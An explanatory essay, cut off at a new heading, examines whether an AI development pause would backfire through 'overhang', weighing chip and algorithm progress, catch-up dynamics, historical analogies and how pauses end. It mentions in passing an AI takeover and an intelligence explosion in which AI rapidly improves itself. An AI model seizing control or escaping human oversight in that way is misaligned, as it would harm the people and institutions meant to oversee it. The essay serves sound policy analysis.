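# Rebuttals to the claim that an AI pause would backfire through overhang

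## The overhang argument and its four premises

The overhang argument is an objection to pausing AI development. It holds that chips would keep improving during a pause and researchers would keep finding better methods, so AI developers would have much more to work with when the pause ended and would use it all at once. AI would then advance faster than anyone could study it or adapt to it, leaving the world in more danger than if nobody had paused. The "overhang" is the capacity for this sudden advance that builds up during the pause.

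Advocates of a pause want time, mainly for safety research and for laws to catch up. If the overhang argument is right, a pause gains that time by shortening the period after it, when AI is more powerful and time is more valuable. Some proposals would halt only the largest AI projects, others would halt all research aimed at stronger AI, and a few would also halt chip production. The argument is stronger against some of these proposals than against others.

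### Compute, algorithms and training runs

Developers build a modern AI model in a *training run*, in which a program feeds the model a huge body of data and gradually adjusts the numbers inside it to improve its outputs. This takes *compute*. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026), an economist's model of how to pace AI, defines compute as specialised chips plus the data centres and electricity that run them. People measure it in numbers of chips or in arithmetic operations. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and the compute behind the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year. More compute lets developers train larger models on more data, and such models do better across a wide range of tasks. A finished model also often gives better answers when it can use more compute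 on a problem.

The other input is *algorithmic progress*, meaning better methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes it either as needing less compute to reach a fixed level of capability or as getting more capability from a fixed amount of compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that, at a rate of about threefold a year, a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024. The true rate is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report* gives a range of two to six times a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates from three to sixty.

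The two inputs multiply. A developer with five times the compute and methods three times as efficient can train a model that would have needed fifteen times the compute a year earlier. (Data is a third input, but it plays little part in the dispute over pauses.)

### What "overhang" has meant

The term "overhang" predates the debate about AI pauses and originally had nothing to do with them. Anders Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarised a talk with Carl Shulman about what would follow once somebody built an AI of human ability. If hardware is the obstacle, the first such AI will need about as much computing power as its makers can afford. They will have little left over for running more copies, and the supply of chips will limit further progress. If software is the obstacle and the key ideas take decades to arrive, hardware will keep improving in the meantime. Once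 the program works, its makers can run many copies of it, run it much faster, or make it much larger. This surplus computing power was the "hardware overhang", and Sandberg and Shulman concluded that human-level AI would bring a gentler transition if it came early. Sandberg also suggested deliberately slowing progress in chips as a possible precaution against a late breakthrough, though he doubted that anyone would want to.

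Nick Bostrom used the phrase in the same sense in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter on *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, Bostrom treats the speed of takeoff as the effort that goes into making the system smarter divided by "recalcitrance", or how hard the system is to improve. Plentiful hardware lowers recalcitrance, since a project can scale its system up by buying or borrowing machines. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Nick Bostrom (2014) described the result as AIs copied across the world's computers until they outnumber people, and thinking perhaps thousands or millions of times faster. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) kept this meaning. An overhang exists if there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems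 by the time someone writes the software.

This kind of overhang can appear without a pause. Slow progress in software is enough, and the consequences come only after human-level AI exists. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) recall that over the past decade some people worried about AI used the idea of overhang to argue for advancing the technology as quickly as possible. These people reasoned that if the smartest systems always used a large share of the world's computing power, no backlog of idle hardware could build up, and change would at least be gradual. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is a bad argument. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) raises a related concern, that cheap and abundant hardware would let many more organisations build a superintelligence. It suggests that large, well-funded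 teams might do well to stay at the frontier of hardware, but acknowledges that this could speed up AI and leave less time for safety work.

As training runs grew, people began to use "overhang" to mean how much bigger the next run could be. In *Taboo "compute overhang"*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2023) found no agreed definition among researchers and got different answers from friends, most commonly that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. Stein-Perlman thought this definition was useless unless it specified the methods, because good enough methods would need very little hardware. Stein-Perlman thought the best definition was that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs, but still preferred that people avoid the term or define it every time. *Computing Overhang*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate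 takes place, uses the term for a situation in which new algorithms suddenly make far better use of existing computing power.

From here on, *overhang* means how much developers could quickly raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and the rules let them, mainly by using more compute. This is close to Stein-Perlman's candidate definition but also covers methods that researchers have found but nobody has yet tried at full scale. A legal cap on training runs creates overhang almost by definition, because it holds developers below what they could otherwise do.

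### Altman, Belrose and Bostrom

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the best-known statement of the argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems generally smarter than humans. Altman sorted the possible futures by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether takeoff is slow or fast, and reported that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was AGI soon with a slow takeoff. Altman argued that short timelines seem easier to coordinate and more likely to bring "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang". A slower takeoff would give people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.

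The sentence does not mention a pause, though the step is a short one, since a pause lengthens timelines. Nor was Altman against every slowdown. The same essay says that leading developers may at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute for new models, and that slowing down at critical junctures will probably be important. (Critics have since set the passage against Altman's plans to expand chip manufacturing, as in *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*.)

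Readers on LessWrong also had trouble with the word "overhang" here. One pointed out that if AGI came very soon, developers would still have plenty of room to scale up their training runs, which looks like a large overhang rather than a small one. Another took Altman to mean that after ten years without work on AGI, hardware would have improved so much that AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The first reader then noted that the phrase "short timelines" doesn't distinguish between two ways AGI could take ten years. People could work on it for ten years, or they could stop for ten years and then build it almost at once. The case against a pause is about the second kind of delay.

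Nora Belrose applied the argument directly to pauses in the essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), written for an online debate in which Matthew Barnett also argued against a pause. Belrose argues that most proposals, including the Future of Life Institute's open letter and the campaign group PauseAI's, leave hardware research alone. Chips have many other uses, so stopping work on them is politically much harder. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar buys in graphics chips doubled about every two and a half years. If that continued through a pause, the same money would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. If the pause were then lifted all at once, developers could use the whole gain for new models. Belrose concedes that lifting it gradually would soften the jump but denies that this would fully solve the problem, and expects governments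 to lift it hastily or haphazardly anyway. Belrose concludes that an imperfect pause would probably add more catastrophic risk through overhang than the extra safety research would remove.

Bostrom (2026) is more guarded. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he asks when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of people now alive count, and he mostly assumes that a decision-maker can choose the date. Near the end, he lists fourteen ways a pause, or the campaign for one, could go wrong in the real world, and overhang is the eleventh. In this scenario, hardware and algorithms improve while AI development is paused, and when the pause ends, the backlog produces explosive advances that are riskier than steady progress would have been. The world will also have missed the chance to learn from living with weaker AI. In a more extreme version, the pause lasts until dangerous systems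 can run on consumer hardware, and then nobody can govern them.

Bostrom assigns no probability to any of this and says that the analysis does not by itself support a particular policy. The paper's motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of its scenarios, the best course includes a pause of months or a few years once AGI-ready systems exist and researchers can study them. Bostrom therefore treats overhang as one hazard of a badly designed pause, along with others such as work moving to less scrupulous countries and a temporary ban becoming permanent.

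### The four premises

None of these authors sets the argument out step by step, and they lean on different parts of it. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause.
2. The pause ends suddenly.
3. Developers then catch up quickly, bringing AI back towards where it would have been without the pause.
4. The fast catch-up does more harm than the delay does good.

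A pause backfires only if all four premises hold. If chips and algorithms don't improve during the pause, there is no backlog to release. If governments lift the pause gradually, they can release the backlog gradually too. If developers need years to turn better chips and untried methods into stronger systems, progress resumes at roughly its old pace. And if a fast catch-up isn't very harmful, the pause has still given the world more time and left it better off.

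Gan's model illustrates how the premises work together. In its main scenario, a leading lab at full speed takes 18 months to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outdoes top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Compute doubles every six months. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, four times the compute makes research twice as fast. A lab that stopped all capability research for the first 12 months while its stock of chips kept growing, and then resumed with the same share of those chips as before, would therefore restart at double speed.

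Research speed doubles every 12 months, so the research done between two dates is proportional to the change in 2^(t/12), where t is the time in months. The unpaused lab reaches the end point in 18 months, after 2^1.5 − 1, or about 1.83, units of research. The paused lab needs the same amount but starts at month 12, so it finishes at the month T for which 2^(T/12) − 2 = 1.83, which is a little after month 23. (Better models speed up research equally in both cases, so that effect cancels out.) The 12-month pause therefore delays the end point by only about five months and shortens the period of development from 18 months to about 11. Any better methods that researchers found during the pause would shorten it further. The scenario's inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than measurements, and the calculation assumes the first three premises.

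In this example, the paused lab reaches every milestone later than it would have without a pause. The delay itself only helps, so any extra danger must come from how quickly the lab advances after the pause. This is why the argument depends so heavily on the fourth premise.

It also shows that the name "overhang argument" is used for two different conclusions. The weak one is that a pause helps less than it seems, because a 12-month pause delays AI by only five months. That follows from continued improvement and some catching up, whether sudden or gradual. A person can accept it and still want a pause, perhaps a longer one or one that also covers chips. The strong conclusion is that a pause does net harm. To reach it from the same numbers, one has to show that losing about seven months from the climb does more harm than the benefit of arriving five months later, plus whatever safety researchers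 learned during the year of standstill. Without that comparison, even good evidence for the first three premises supports only the weak conclusion. Belrose draws the strong conclusion for any pause that governments are likely to manage, while Bostrom says only that it could be true.

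## Do chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause?

The first premise assumes that a pause stops AI developers from training stronger models but barely affects the industries that supply them. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a LessWrong essay from August 2023, disputes this. It divides the inputs to AI progress into hardware, algorithms and supporting infrastructure, which ranges from software for managing large training runs to highly skilled teams working in one place. It argues that developers would want less of all three if they couldn't use them to build better models. Chipmakers would then invest less in new designs and factories, labs would pay for less research, and fewer people would enter the field. According to the essay, AI might jump ahead after a pause that held back only one input while the others grew at full speed, but a real pause would probably slow nearly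 all of them.

### Would chipmakers keep going?

The essay's main evidence is the chip shortage of 2023. Chipmakers had expanded cautiously during a boom, so they would presumably be even more cautious after losing their largest customers. The LessWrong user yams has since added that AI progress has greatly accelerated chip manufacturing, so it is odd to assume that chips would advance just as fast without it. Another user pointed to the nuclear power plants that companies are building or restarting to supply data centres.

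Some opponents of a pause also expect it to slow progress. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) attributes AI progress to growing investment and to Moore's law, the long-run improvement in chips. wolajacy argues that investors are easily scared, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter" in which investment dries up and only Moore's law still drives progress. That prediction is hard to reconcile with a huge overhang, though it may still be a reason to oppose a pause.

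Readers of the 2023 essay replied that chipmakers have customers besides a handful of AI labs. Nvidia built its business on video games, and people would keep using existing AI models, probably more each year. Robotics could also add demand. Several also thought supply matters more than demand, because expertise is scarce and physical limits restrict how fast anyone can build factories. One added that chipmakers' existing commitments would keep hardware research going for a few years regardless of demand.

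These replies are more convincing about the quality of chips than about their quantity. Belrose's figure for the computing power that a dollar buys amounts to growth of about 1.3-fold a year, but it predates the current boom in AI spending. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate of about the same rate from the research group Epoch AI. If the boom has hardly changed this rate, a pause might not change it much either.

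The total supply of AI chips has grown much faster, by about 3.3-fold a year according to an estimate reported in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). If that estimate counts chips by their computing power, better value for money explains a factor of only 1.3, and higher spending explains the remaining factor of about 2.5. If a pause reduced that spending, gamers would be unlikely to replace it, because AI developers now buy specialised chips that are of little use for games.

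Demand from users of existing models might replace some of the chip demand lost during a pause. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a company that devotes 64% of its compute to research on stronger models and 19% to serving customers. Pausing that research would leave most of the company's chips idle unless customers wanted far more compute. Larsen and Dean propose moving compute from capability research to customers and safety work, and a company that found enough customers would have good reason to keep buying chips. The effect of a pause on chip demand therefore depends partly on what developers are allowed to do with their chips during it.

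### The 32,000-fold jump

Logan, a commenter on the 2023 essay, estimated how much overhang could build up in a three-year pause. Logan expected Nvidia to release three new generations of graphics card in that time. Logan judged the RTX 4090 to be four times as good as the 3090 at running AI models, and three such steps make 4³, or 64. Algorithms had historically improved faster than hardware, so Logan allowed them a factor of 64 too. Spending on the largest training runs had been tripling every year, but Logan assumed that it would only double, which gives 2³, or 8. The three factors multiply to 32,768.

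The hardware figure is much too high. Nvidia released the 3090 in 2020, the 4090 in 2022 and the 5090 in January 2025, so it releases one or two generations in three years, not three. Comparing two gaming cards is also a poor way to estimate the cost of training. At a growth rate of 1.3-fold a year, computing power per dollar rises about 2.2-fold in three years and takes about sixteen years to rise 64-fold.

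Logan's figure for algorithms has held up better. It amounts to a fourfold improvement a year, and the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect include 3, 3.5 and 10 times a year. The table below repeats the calculation with 3 and 10. "Spending frozen" means that developers can spend as much on a run as before, but on chips that give better value.

| Assumption for the three years | Chips and spending | Algorithms | Product |
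|---|---|---|---|
| Logan's figures | 512 | 64 | about 32,800 |
| Chip supply grows 3.3-fold a year, algorithms 3-fold | 36 | 27 | about 970 |
| Chip supply grows 3.3-fold a year, algorithms 10-fold | 36 | 1,000 | about 36,000 |
| Spending frozen, algorithms 3-fold a year | 2.2 | 27 | about 59 |
| Spending frozen, algorithms 10-fold a year | 2.2 | 1,000 | about 2,200 |
| Spending and algorithms both frozen | 2.2 | 1 | 2.2 |

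Logan's total is still possible, but only if the highest estimate for algorithms is right and demand for chips is unaffected. If the demand argument is right and spending stops growing, the total falls about sixteenfold. Even so, 59 is a large factor, close to the 64 that Logan thought was more than the difference between OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4. But three years of ordinary growth without a pause would produce as much progress as the second and third rows show, so the pause affects when and how quickly that progress happens.

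Algorithms also matter more than chips in the table's estimates. Replacing the low estimate for algorithms with the high one multiplies the total by 37, which is more than chips and spending contribute together.

### Pauses that cover chips

A pause can also cover hardware. One reader of the 2023 essay preferred pausing the most advanced hardware to pausing training runs, arguing that the industry can't easily make up for a five-year delay to a large chip factory but can more easily recover lost time in software.

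In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft a treaty that would cover both chips and algorithms. The institute regards superintelligence built with anything like current methods as a threat to human survival. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which could last for decades. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a hundredth the size of the largest so far, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

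Its rules on chips have several parts:

- Owners must keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor.
- Inspectors track new AI chips from the factory to the data centre. A factory that they can't monitor must stop making AI chips.
- The agreement's governing council may cap the number of AI chips made each year, leaving room to replace old chips and expand modestly for approved uses.
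- Nobody may design faster or more efficient AI chips, or research better ways of manufacturing them.

The annual cap is optional and production continues by default, so the stock of chips could still grow under the agreement, though the chips themselves would stop improving. Scher and colleagues considered halting production completely but decided that AI chips were too useful for permitted purposes. They included the optional cap to address a risk similar to overhang, that too much manufacturing capacity would let a country leave the agreement and build superintelligence before others could react.

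Belrose doubted that limits on chips were politically realistic. Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't yet have the will for any of this, but they make a good case that monitoring is practical. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine that those factories need. Inspectors could also tell AI chips from phone chips fairly easily. The ban on manufacturing research looks harder to confine to AI, because AI chips and phone chips are made with some of the same processes.

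The agreement would create some overhang even if chips did not improve. Existing data centres could train a model at a hundred times the limit as soon as the limit ended. But that first hundredfold increase would only return developers to the scale they had reached before the agreement.

### Do algorithms need large training runs?

A ban on large training runs wouldn't necessarily stop research into better methods, because most research compute goes to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research compute on the final training runs of its models. One reader of the 2023 essay thought a pause on only the largest runs would leave about 90% of the overhang problem in place.

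How much research would continue depends on whether discoveries made at small scale also work at large scale. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that training methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or nearly threefold a year. They also judged that newer methods had a negligible effect on how quickly models improve with size. If so, a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one, and researchers confined to small models could keep making progress at close to the usual pace.

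Barnett examined how much compute it took to discover 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. Where the paper that introduced an innovation gave enough detail, he added up the operations used in its experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware. Nine of the 36 needed almost no training because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. About half would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute that trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and about half with only eight H100 chips.

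These numbers exclude the leading labs' private research, much of the later work to confirm that an idea holds up in larger models, and failed experiments, which papers seldom report. They also weight every innovation equally. Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the number of operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median one will need about 10^24 operations by 2028. Barnett thinks compute caps at that level might slow progress, but concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow it dramatically. He also helped draft the international agreement, which bans research on better training methods for this reason. According to the agreement, if training became three times as efficient each year, the size of cluster that inspectors must watch would shrink by two-thirds a year, until ordinary home computers became dangerous.

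In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reached a conclusion more favourable to compute caps. They trained small language models with and without particular improvements and measured how much extra compute the older versions needed to do equally well. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. The individual gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the measured combined gain was only 7.9-fold. Even after adding improvements they had not tested, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain in small models, far below 22,000-fold.

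They found that much of the missing gain came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They compared it with an older design, the LSTM, in models of up to 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

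Suppose a model's avoidable error falls in proportion to C^(−a) under the old design and C^(−b) under the new one, where C is compute and b is larger than a. To match an old model trained with compute C, the new design needs compute proportional to C^(a/b), so the saving grows as C^(1−a/b). If a/b were 0.8, a hundred times more compute would make the saving about 2.5 times larger. If a and b were equal, the saving would be the same at every scale, as Ho and colleagues had assumed.

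Gundlach and colleagues project that, at the compute of leading models in 2023, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was several hundredfold and the total gain from all the changes was 3,360-fold. The transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data accounted for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold. They infer that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress. However, they extrapolate a long way from small models, and modest errors in the exponents would change the multipliers considerably. Their analysis also stops at 2023, before recent gains from training models to reason.

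The two studies disagree more about what a cap would do than about the facts. Barnett measures how much compute a discovery takes, whereas Gundlach and colleagues measure how much the discovery helps at different scales. The transformer illustrates both. Its inventors developed it on a single machine with eight graphics chips, using a total of about 4 × 10^19 operations, and most of its value appeared only in much larger models. A cap on large runs in 2017 would have postponed that benefit without preventing the invention.

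This is awkward for supporters of a pause that stops only large runs. Such a pause would hold down what AI can do while it lasted, and more effectively than you would expect from the usual figure of threefold a year. But researchers could meanwhile find methods whose full benefit appeared only when the cap ended, creating the backlog that the overhang argument predicts. The backlog would be limited because a method with large benefits at scale may look unremarkable in a small model, or even worse than existing methods. Researchers under a cap would overlook some of these methods and could not be sure that the others would work at scale.

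Cunningham and colleagues summarise the findings of Gundlach's team as 1.5-fold algorithmic progress a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. With spending frozen, the 59-fold total in the table would fall to about 7-fold at the small-scale rate. That is a reasonable guess at how much more a developer could do within the cap after three years, but it excludes any extra gain from using the new methods in larger models.

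### Would scarcity make researchers more inventive?

A compute cap might also redirect research. In a discussion with Stein-Perlman, one reader argued that labs neglect efficiency because they can get results by using more chips. Researchers who knew they would get no more compute for years would look for different methods than researchers who expected twice as much next year. If some of those methods also worked in large models, AI could end up more capable at a given level of compute than without the cap.

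Stein-Perlman doubted that a pause would make algorithms improve faster. Labs already had enough money for research on algorithms, and if large efficiency gains were within reach, it was hard to see why labs hadn't already pursued them. Staff might move from scaling up training runs to inventing better methods, but Stein-Perlman had a vague sense that research labour doesn't transfer so easily. Some improvements also become possible only at larger scales. Stein-Perlman had little confidence in this view and said that contrary opinions from people at major labs would change it.

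The reader conceded that the easiest gains under a cap would probably come from methods that work only in small models, since labs have had no reason to look for them. Barnett likewise expects strong caps to favour innovations that are cheap to develop and suit smaller systems. Such methods could weaken a cap while in force, but they would add little to a jump afterwards. There is little direct evidence on how well extra researchers can make up for missing compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite one inconclusive attempt to measure this from price changes.

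Past rates of progress are a doubtful guide to progress during a pause, because all the inputs to research were growing at the time. Staff numbers at leading labs roughly doubled or tripled each year. In most industries, maintaining the same rate of improvement takes more and more research effort, so if staff and compute stopped growing, algorithms would probably keep improving, but more slowly.

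AI systems could change that by doing more of the research themselves. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with human labour and compute held fixed, which is close to what a strict cap would create. For that to happen in their model, each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate since the arrival of coding agents is about 9%, and it has been rising. By this estimate, AI research would not keep accelerating on its own during a pause that began now, but it might if the pause began after the figure passed 15%. This possibility is probably the best defence of the first premise. It also gives supporters of a pause a reason to start it early, or to make it cover research as well.

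### Pauses that cover research

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes two forms of "capability pause" at a single leading lab. In the first, the lab stops all its frontier training runs. In the second, it also stops small-scale research aimed at making AI more capable. Staff would move to safety research and products. The lab could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. Barnett's findings suggest that the choice of form matters a great deal, since the first would allow many of the small-scale experiments that have produced new methods. The second would stop them inside the lab, though other companies and universities could continue.

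Larsen and Dean's proposal falls between these two. They would let capability research continue but limit it to 15% of each company's compute. They roughly estimate that this would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year if it began in January 2027. They expect that to be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to establish a more durable policy.

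The draft international agreement goes furthest by banning research on better general-purpose training methods everywhere. This ban would be harder to enforce than the agreement's limits on chips, because clusters of up to 16 H100s would go unmonitored and about half of the innovations Barnett studied would have been possible with eight H100s. Inspectors would have to track people instead of chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and suggest interviews, checks on where researchers work, auditors inside high-risk organisations and rewards for whistleblowers.

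## Would developers catch up when a pause ended?

AI won't necessarily leap ahead after a pause, even if chips and methods improve throughout it. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a cap on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the cap ends suddenly or developers evade it, and progress then returns largely to where it would have been without the cap. If a cap lasts and nobody can evade it, what developers could do without it doesn't matter.

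### Catching up or carrying on

Stein-Perlman compares two simple models of what happens when a lab resumes building larger AI systems. In the first, progress follows an underlying curve, and the lab jumps back to it as soon as it is allowed to. In the second, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause leaves the lab permanently two years behind where it would have been. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where.

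The jump-back model leaves out what developers learn from each training run. A run of 10^28 operations would go better if the lab had done one of 10^27 a year earlier, though Stein-Perlman can't say how much better. The model also leaves out how AI progress leads to more progress. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for larger runs. They also attract researchers, produce useful data and speed up research as tools. Frightening capabilities may make companies or governments hold back, but Stein-Perlman judges that, overall, these effects speed progress up. A lab coming out of a pause would therefore have less money, less talent and poorer tools than it would have had without the pause.

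How much a lab would lose depends on the terms of the pause. A company barred only from larger training runs could still sell its existing models, keep most of its staff, and use coding agents built before the pause. Developers could also make some of the jump without experience of larger runs. A reader of Stein-Perlman's analysis estimated that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train but could run on about eight. If chips kept accumulating, developers could run many more copies of their existing models, and once AI can do research, more copies would make research faster. This is the best reply to the point about learning from successive runs, and it gets stronger as AI does more of the research.

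### A worked example

Stein-Perlman also illustrates the problem with a lab that would normally increase its training compute tenfold a year but is only allowed to double it each year under a cap. After three years, the lab has reached 8 times its starting level instead of 1,000 times, a 125-fold gap. The table continues the example for two years after the cap ends, with compute in multiples of the starting level.

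| After the cap | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| There was never a cap | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Full catch-up within a year | 8 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Half the gap closes (on a logarithmic scale) | 8 | about 900 | about 9,000 |
| No catch-up | 8 | 80 | 800 |
| A new limit of 50-fold growth a year | 8 | 400 | 20,000 |

With full catch-up, compute grows 1,250-fold in a single year. If there is no catch-up, it grows at its usual tenfold rate and the lab stays about two years behind. In the last row, a government lifts the cap gradually. The lab's gap with the uncapped path shrinks by a factor of five each year, and the lab catches up after three years, in year 6. If growth were limited to 20-fold a year, catching up would take seven years, and under a tenfold limit it would never happen. A government that can still enforce a limit when the pause ends can therefore choose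 how fast developers catch up.

The example exaggerates the likely jump. The tenfold rate includes gains from AI progress speeding up further progress, so even an unrestricted lab wouldn't fully catch up. The compute behind leading models has grown about fivefold a year, which would make the gap after three years about 16-fold. A lab would also need enough chips to close the gap. If OpenAI used only a tenth of its 2024 research compute on final training runs, it could have made those runs about ten times larger by giving up all its other experiments. To go further, it would have needed more chips or longer runs. A jump of a hundredfold or more within a year is plausible mainly if developers have kept accumulating chips for other purposes.

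### Have other technologies caught up?

Stein-Perlman doubted that good historical comparisons existed. Three months later, AI Impacts published Jeffrey Heninger's search for some, *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023). Heninger took several hundred graphs from 21 AI Impacts case studies, part of its research on sudden technological progress, and from the 135 entries of the Performance Curve Database, most of which record a technology's cost and production over time. He looked for steady growth, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. He counted a match only if something external, such as a war or a law, had caused the pause and better inputs had driven the recovery.

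Heninger's closest match to an overhang was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers couldn't easily get a jet engine until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car first broke the record, and speeds rose extremely fast for two years, though not quite to the old trend. Then progress stopped again. Heninger notes that few people had much reason to spend money on the record. If it had mattered more, someone might have put a jet engine in a car earlier, and progress might have been smoother.

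Optical cables fit the expected pattern better, but their pause had a technical cause, since the next generation of cable needed three new developments at once. Heninger also looked at Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Industry improved greatly in those years, so one might expect alcohol to have been much cheaper afterwards. He found no usable price data, but people drank less after the ban than before it. That is weak evidence about production costs, because taxes, state laws and the Depression also affected how much people drank.

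Heninger's last comparison is with nuclear power, whose construction costs fell in the 1960s until stricter safety rules raised them again. Supporters of nuclear power hope that looser rules would cut costs about tenfold, back to the level of the 1960s. Nobody expects costs to fall a millionfold, to where they would be now if the earlier decline had continued. Heninger admits that the decline probably wouldn't have lasted anyway.

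He concludes that overhang is plausible but shouldn't be the default expectation, and that AI would more likely resume at a similar or slower pace. Besides weaker demand for chips during a pause, he gives two reasons. Governments seldom lift bans completely, and bans destroy the hype that new technologies depend on. Investors move their money elsewhere, and if a ban lasts more than a few years, students choose other careers and researchers leave. Investors might come back quickly, but researchers would take longer to replace.

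This search is weaker evidence than its several hundred graphs make it seem. A graph can test the overhang argument only if an external cause stopped the technology, the technology's main input kept improving, and the obstacle then disappeared. Probably few of the graphs met all three conditions, and Heninger doesn't say how many did. The land speed record came close to meeting them, and it jumped. The search does show that technologies don't always catch up rapidly, so anyone who predicts that AI will needs reasons specific to AI. For example, developers can copy a finished model at once, and they can turn money into compute more directly than most industries can turn money into progress. The point about hype is also weaker than it was in 2023, because AI companies now earn far more from products that people already use. Opponents of a pause who still expect it to end AI's momentum, as wolajacy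 does, have to give up the third premise.

### How pauses end

Heninger expects a temporary ban to last beyond its planned end. Legislatures find it easier to pass rules than to repeal them. The coalition that won the ban will still be there when the ban is due to expire, while the industry that opposes it will probably have lost money and influence. When bans do end, they often leave restrictions behind. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year, a conference at Asilomar replaced the halt with strict guidelines. Regulators have since relaxed some of them, but the rules are still tighter than they were before 1974.

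Matthew Barnett, who sided with Belrose in the 2023 debate (and is not the Barnett who studied algorithmic innovations), counted the same episode as a moratorium that ended quickly. He contrasted it with bans that became indefinite, such as those on human cloning. Germany's 2011 nuclear moratorium was supposed to last three months but became part of a complete phase-out. Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. He expected governments to extend a pause by default because he saw no way to prove that an AI system is safe.

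Barnett also worried about the opposite outcome, in which a pause ends and AI jumps almost overnight. He connects the two outcomes, because a longer pause allows a larger jump, and people who see the jump coming may refuse to end the pause or end it only very slowly. Someone unsure how a pause will end can reasonably fear both. But ending a pause slowly is also the remedy for overhang. Barnett objects to a slow ending because it would delay AI's benefits for as long as an indefinite ban might, which is separate from the claim that a pause makes AI more dangerous.

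Most of Heninger's reasons concern domestic law, and agreements between rival countries are less durable. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) points out that Russia and the United States maintained their nuclear arms treaties for decades, but that the last one lapsed in 2026 after a suspension over Ukraine, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Barnett's list of lasting bans includes the halt to nuclear tests that began in 1958, but the Soviet Union broke that halt in 1961, and there were more tests in 1962 than in any other year. The treaty that banned tests above ground did not come until 1963.

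Domestic caps can also end abruptly. According to Stein-Perlman, the law could expire without being renewed, a court could strike it down, or the government could repeal it after a foreign rival makes a startling advance. Stein-Perlman advises deciding in advance what will follow a cap, such as safety audits of large training runs or a ceiling that rises in stages.

A pause can also fail because people evade it. Barnett noted that the price of computation has halved every two or three years since 1945, so even a ban that made hardware eleven times as expensive would lose its effect in about a decade. As the cost of a dangerous system fell, more people could build one in secret. That would be a reason not to pause indefinitely, but each of these people would start with little compute, so the danger is different from that of a whole industry resuming development at once.

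### Plan A and the "dry tinder"

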